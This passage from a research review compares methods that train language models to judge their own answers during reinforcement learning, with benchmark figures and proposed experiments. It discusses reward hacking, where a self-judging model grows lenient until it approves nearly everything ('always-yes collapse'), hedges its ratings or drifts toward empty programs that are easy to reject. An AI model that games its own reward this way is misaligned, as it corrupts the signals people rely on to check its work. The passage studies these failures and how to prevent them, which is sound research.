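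| System | Judging practice | Source of the labels | Answering | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, 7B | Its own new answers, one at a time | Known answers | 41.7 → 42.9 | 46.6 → 69.2 |
| SPARK, 7B, images | Its own new answers, singly and in pairs, with corrections | Known answers | 55.2 → 58.8 | 50.0 → 54.1 |
| V1, 4B | Pairs of its own new programs | Program tests | +2.9, +2.7 and +8.7 on three tests | Not compared directly |

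RISE improved answering only slightly, by 0.4, 1.0 and 1.2 points for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Its measured gains in judging were much larger, but they depend partly on how often the model is wrong. After ordinary training, the smallest model judged its answers correctly 26.8% of the time, close to the 24.0% it would have scored by approving everything. RISE raised its judging accuracy to 74.5%. But the model answered only 24.4% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored about 76% by rejecting everything, provided the wrong answers were in the right format. On MATH, it solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 75.9% of its answers correctly, so it had clearly learned to tell right answers from wrong ones there. The 7-billion-parameter model's judging accuracy averaged 69.2%, also better than the roughly 57% it would have scored by rejecting everything.

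SPARK's advantage in answering is smaller than it looks in the table. Its scores appear to include a step in which the model checks and revises its answers. With the same step, the model trained by ordinary GRPO scored 56.6%, which leaves SPARK 2.2 points ahead. The step lowered the untrained model's score from 49.1% to 39.9%, so a model needs some training before it can safely revise its own work.

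The comparison in *V1* matches computation more closely. For each problem, the ordinary run wrote eight programs, while the combined run wrote four programs and four judgments. Training the model to judge programs in pairs also worked better than training it to rate them one at a time. On one version of LiveCodeBench, the model trained on pairs chose a correct program from 16 candidates 53.9% of the time, compared with 47.4% for the model trained on single programs.

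In RISE, as in *V1*, practice at judging worked best on the model's latest answers. When the practice used answers that a finished policy had written in advance, the models answered about as well but judged much less accurately.

In all these systems, the reward for an answer still comes from a rule. *SPARK* describes a loop in which better judging improves the policy's reward, but the model's verdicts aren't used to compute that reward. The experiments therefore show that one set of weights can learn both to answer and to judge, but not what happens when the model's own verdict becomes its reward.

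### How self-judging collapses

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, tested this at Cohere with a 7-billion-parameter model. Another model first turns each request into a checklist, such as whether the answer has exactly three bullet points, is about Paris and avoids the word "travel". The policy writes an answer and then judges whether it satisfies each item. The more items it marks as satisfied, the higher its reward. Without further safeguards, the model's score on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

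Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p, always approves its correct answers and approves wrong ones with probability a. Its expected reward is

p + (1 − p)a

With p = 0.3 and a = 0.2, the reward is 0.44. Raising p to 0.4 through better answers increases the reward to 0.52, while raising a to 0.4 through more lenient judging increases it to 0.58. If the model approves everything, the reward is 1 however bad the answers are. A policy can exploit a fixed judge only by finding answers that the judge already overrates. With shared weights, an update can also make the judge more lenient, which increases the reward just as better answers would.

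Dash and colleagues call the result "always-yes collapse". Once the judge approves nearly everything, GRPO may magnify the small random differences in reward that remain, which could explain why accuracy fell instead of levelling off.

*V1* describes two other failures that can occur even when tests provide the labels. One is hedging. Let y be 1 for a program that passes its tests and 0 for one that fails, and let v be the model's rating on a scale from 0 to 1. If the reward is 1 − |v − y|, a judge that can't tell good programs from bad ones gets 0.5 on average by guessing 0 or 1 at random, and exactly 0.5 by rating everything 0.5, so the reward doesn't favor committing to an answer. *V1* therefore gives the reward only when v is within 0.2 of y. A rating of 0.5 then gets nothing, while a random guess of 0 or 1 is still rewarded half the time.

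The other failure makes the answers worse. On a problem the model can't solve, a serious attempt and an empty program both earn 0 for answering. But the empty program is easier to reject, so it earns more reward for judging, and the model can drift towards empty or obviously broken programs. *V1* prevents this by training the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program, but the model then gets no practice at judging on problems it never solves.

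### Keeping a self-judge accurate

Dash and colleagues prevent the collapse with a combination of safeguards. They train the model on labelled examples of satisfied and unsatisfied checklist items, which give the judge a standard that doesn't depend on the policy. They also have the judge give several verdicts on each item and count the item as satisfied only if at least 75% are "yes". They add items from the model's own new answers to the training examples when the verdicts are clear enough, meaning at least 75% or at most 37.5% are "yes".

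Finally, a penalty makes "yes" verdicts less likely on answers that failed the checklist as a whole. The penalty also applies to items those answers did satisfy, so making it too strong can teach the judge to reject good work. The table shows IFEval scores after 100 steps for successive versions of the method.

| Setup | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9 |
| Labelled examples, three verdicts, strong penalty | 74.8 |
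| Weaker penalty | 75.6 |
| Examples from the model's own answers added | 76.3 |
| Eight verdicts instead of three | 77.0 |

Each adjustment raised the score by only about four of IFEval's 541 prompts, so its contribution is uncertain. The runs were also a quarter as long as the one that collapsed, so they don't show whether the judge would stay accurate in longer training.

Repeated verdicts correct a judge's occasional mistakes but not its habitual ones. If a judge approves a certain wrong answer 30% of the time, and voting requires at least six approvals out of eight, the answer passes about 1% of the time. If the judge approves it 90% of the time, it passes 96% of the time, so voting makes the mistake slightly more frequent. Only outside information, such as a labelled example, can reveal that the judge's usual verdict is wrong.

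### Agreement as the only anchor

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, do without labels altogether. Their method, TTRL-CoCoV, samples many answers to each question and measures what share of them agree on the most common answer. It then treats the question in one of three ways:

- When agreement is high, the most common answer becomes the label for both answering and judging.
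- When agreement is low, the same model judges the leading candidates several times each. Among those it approves more than half the time, the most common becomes the label. If it approves none, training skips the question.
- In between, the most common answer becomes the label without any judging, because the researchers found that verdicts added almost nothing there.

The judge is trained on easy questions and then helps choose labels for hard ones. The reward for judging penalises approving a wrong answer more than rejecting a right one.

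Averaged over six tests, Qwen3-4B scored 31.3% before training, 32.7% after training on majority votes alone, 42.5% with this method and 45.6% with ordinary GRPO using known answers. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the corresponding scores were 31.1%, 38.2%, 44.4% and 50.6%. The judge's accuracy rose during training, whereas a frozen judge became less accurate as the policy changed.

The judge accounts for only part of the improvement over majority voting. The method also rewards correct answers of unusual length and uses an objective that favours finding at least one right answer among several. On low-agreement questions, where the judge was most useful, the labels it chose were at best a little over five points more accurate than those chosen by majority vote.

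Agreement among answers is also weak evidence that they are correct. If 14 of 16 answers to 17 × 24 are 398, the method treats 398 as correct, rewards the policy for it and trains the judge to approve it, even though the right answer is 408. The gains show that confident majorities were right often enough on these tests, but the same method would reinforce errors on questions where a model is confidently wrong.

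### Is an independent judge worth its cost?

Updates to the policy can't make a judge with its own weights more lenient. If the judge was also trained differently, it may catch mistakes the policy misses. A separate copy of the policy has only the first advantage. If the policy computes 17 × 4 as 58, an exact copy is likely to make the same mistake and approve the answer.

Dash and colleagues also trained the policy with several fixed judges, using the same checklists, and the IFEval scores after 200 steps show the difference.

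| Fixed judge | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Copy of the starting policy | 73.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.0 |

The copy started with the same blind spots as the self-judge that collapsed, but the policy's score stayed where it began. Keeping the judge's weights fixed therefore seems to have prevented the collapse, although this run was half as long. It did not make the policy better. The gpt-oss judges worked much better, but they are also stronger models, so the gain may come more from their ability than from their independence.

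Most of the evidence that it helps to train the judge differently from the model it judges comes from choosing among finished answers. Lu and colleagues found that judges help most in this setting when the answers come from a different model family. The effect could be larger in reinforcement learning, where the policy has many chances to repeat any mistake the judge approves.

A second model takes up memory and has to run during training. *SPARK* estimates that a separate reward model roughly doubles the GPU cost. Sharing weights saves the memory, but the model still has to generate tokens for its verdicts. Labelling data for a shared judge also costs money, and a developer could use the same labels to train a separate judge.

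To test whether the benefits of independence outweigh this drawback, researchers could train copies of one policy on problems whose answers they know but mostly withhold from the models. Each trainable judge would get the same small labelled set and the policy's latest answers. The judge from another model family would have to start out about as accurate as the judge copied from the policy, so that a difference in initial accuracy doesn't explain the result.

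| Comparison | What a difference would measure |
|---|---|
| Frozen copy and updated copy | The value of keeping the judge current |
| Updated copy and shared weights | The effect of sharing weights |
| Updated copy and updated judge from another family | The effect of shared blind spots |

All the runs would have the same compute budget and last well beyond 400 steps. The withheld answers would show how accurate each policy had become and which wrong answers its judge approved. The policy's repeated mistakes would be the most informative cases. A second model would be worth running if a judge from another family rejected those mistakes while an updated copy approved them, but not if a judge that shares the policy's weights did as well as either separate judge.

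The same design would work for critics, with the reward based on the policy's revisions. The frozen critic should first learn to give useful advice to the starting policy, and every policy should train on new answers. If the frozen critic later became less useful, the cause would be staleness, which the experiments with ECHO and on WritingBench could not isolate.
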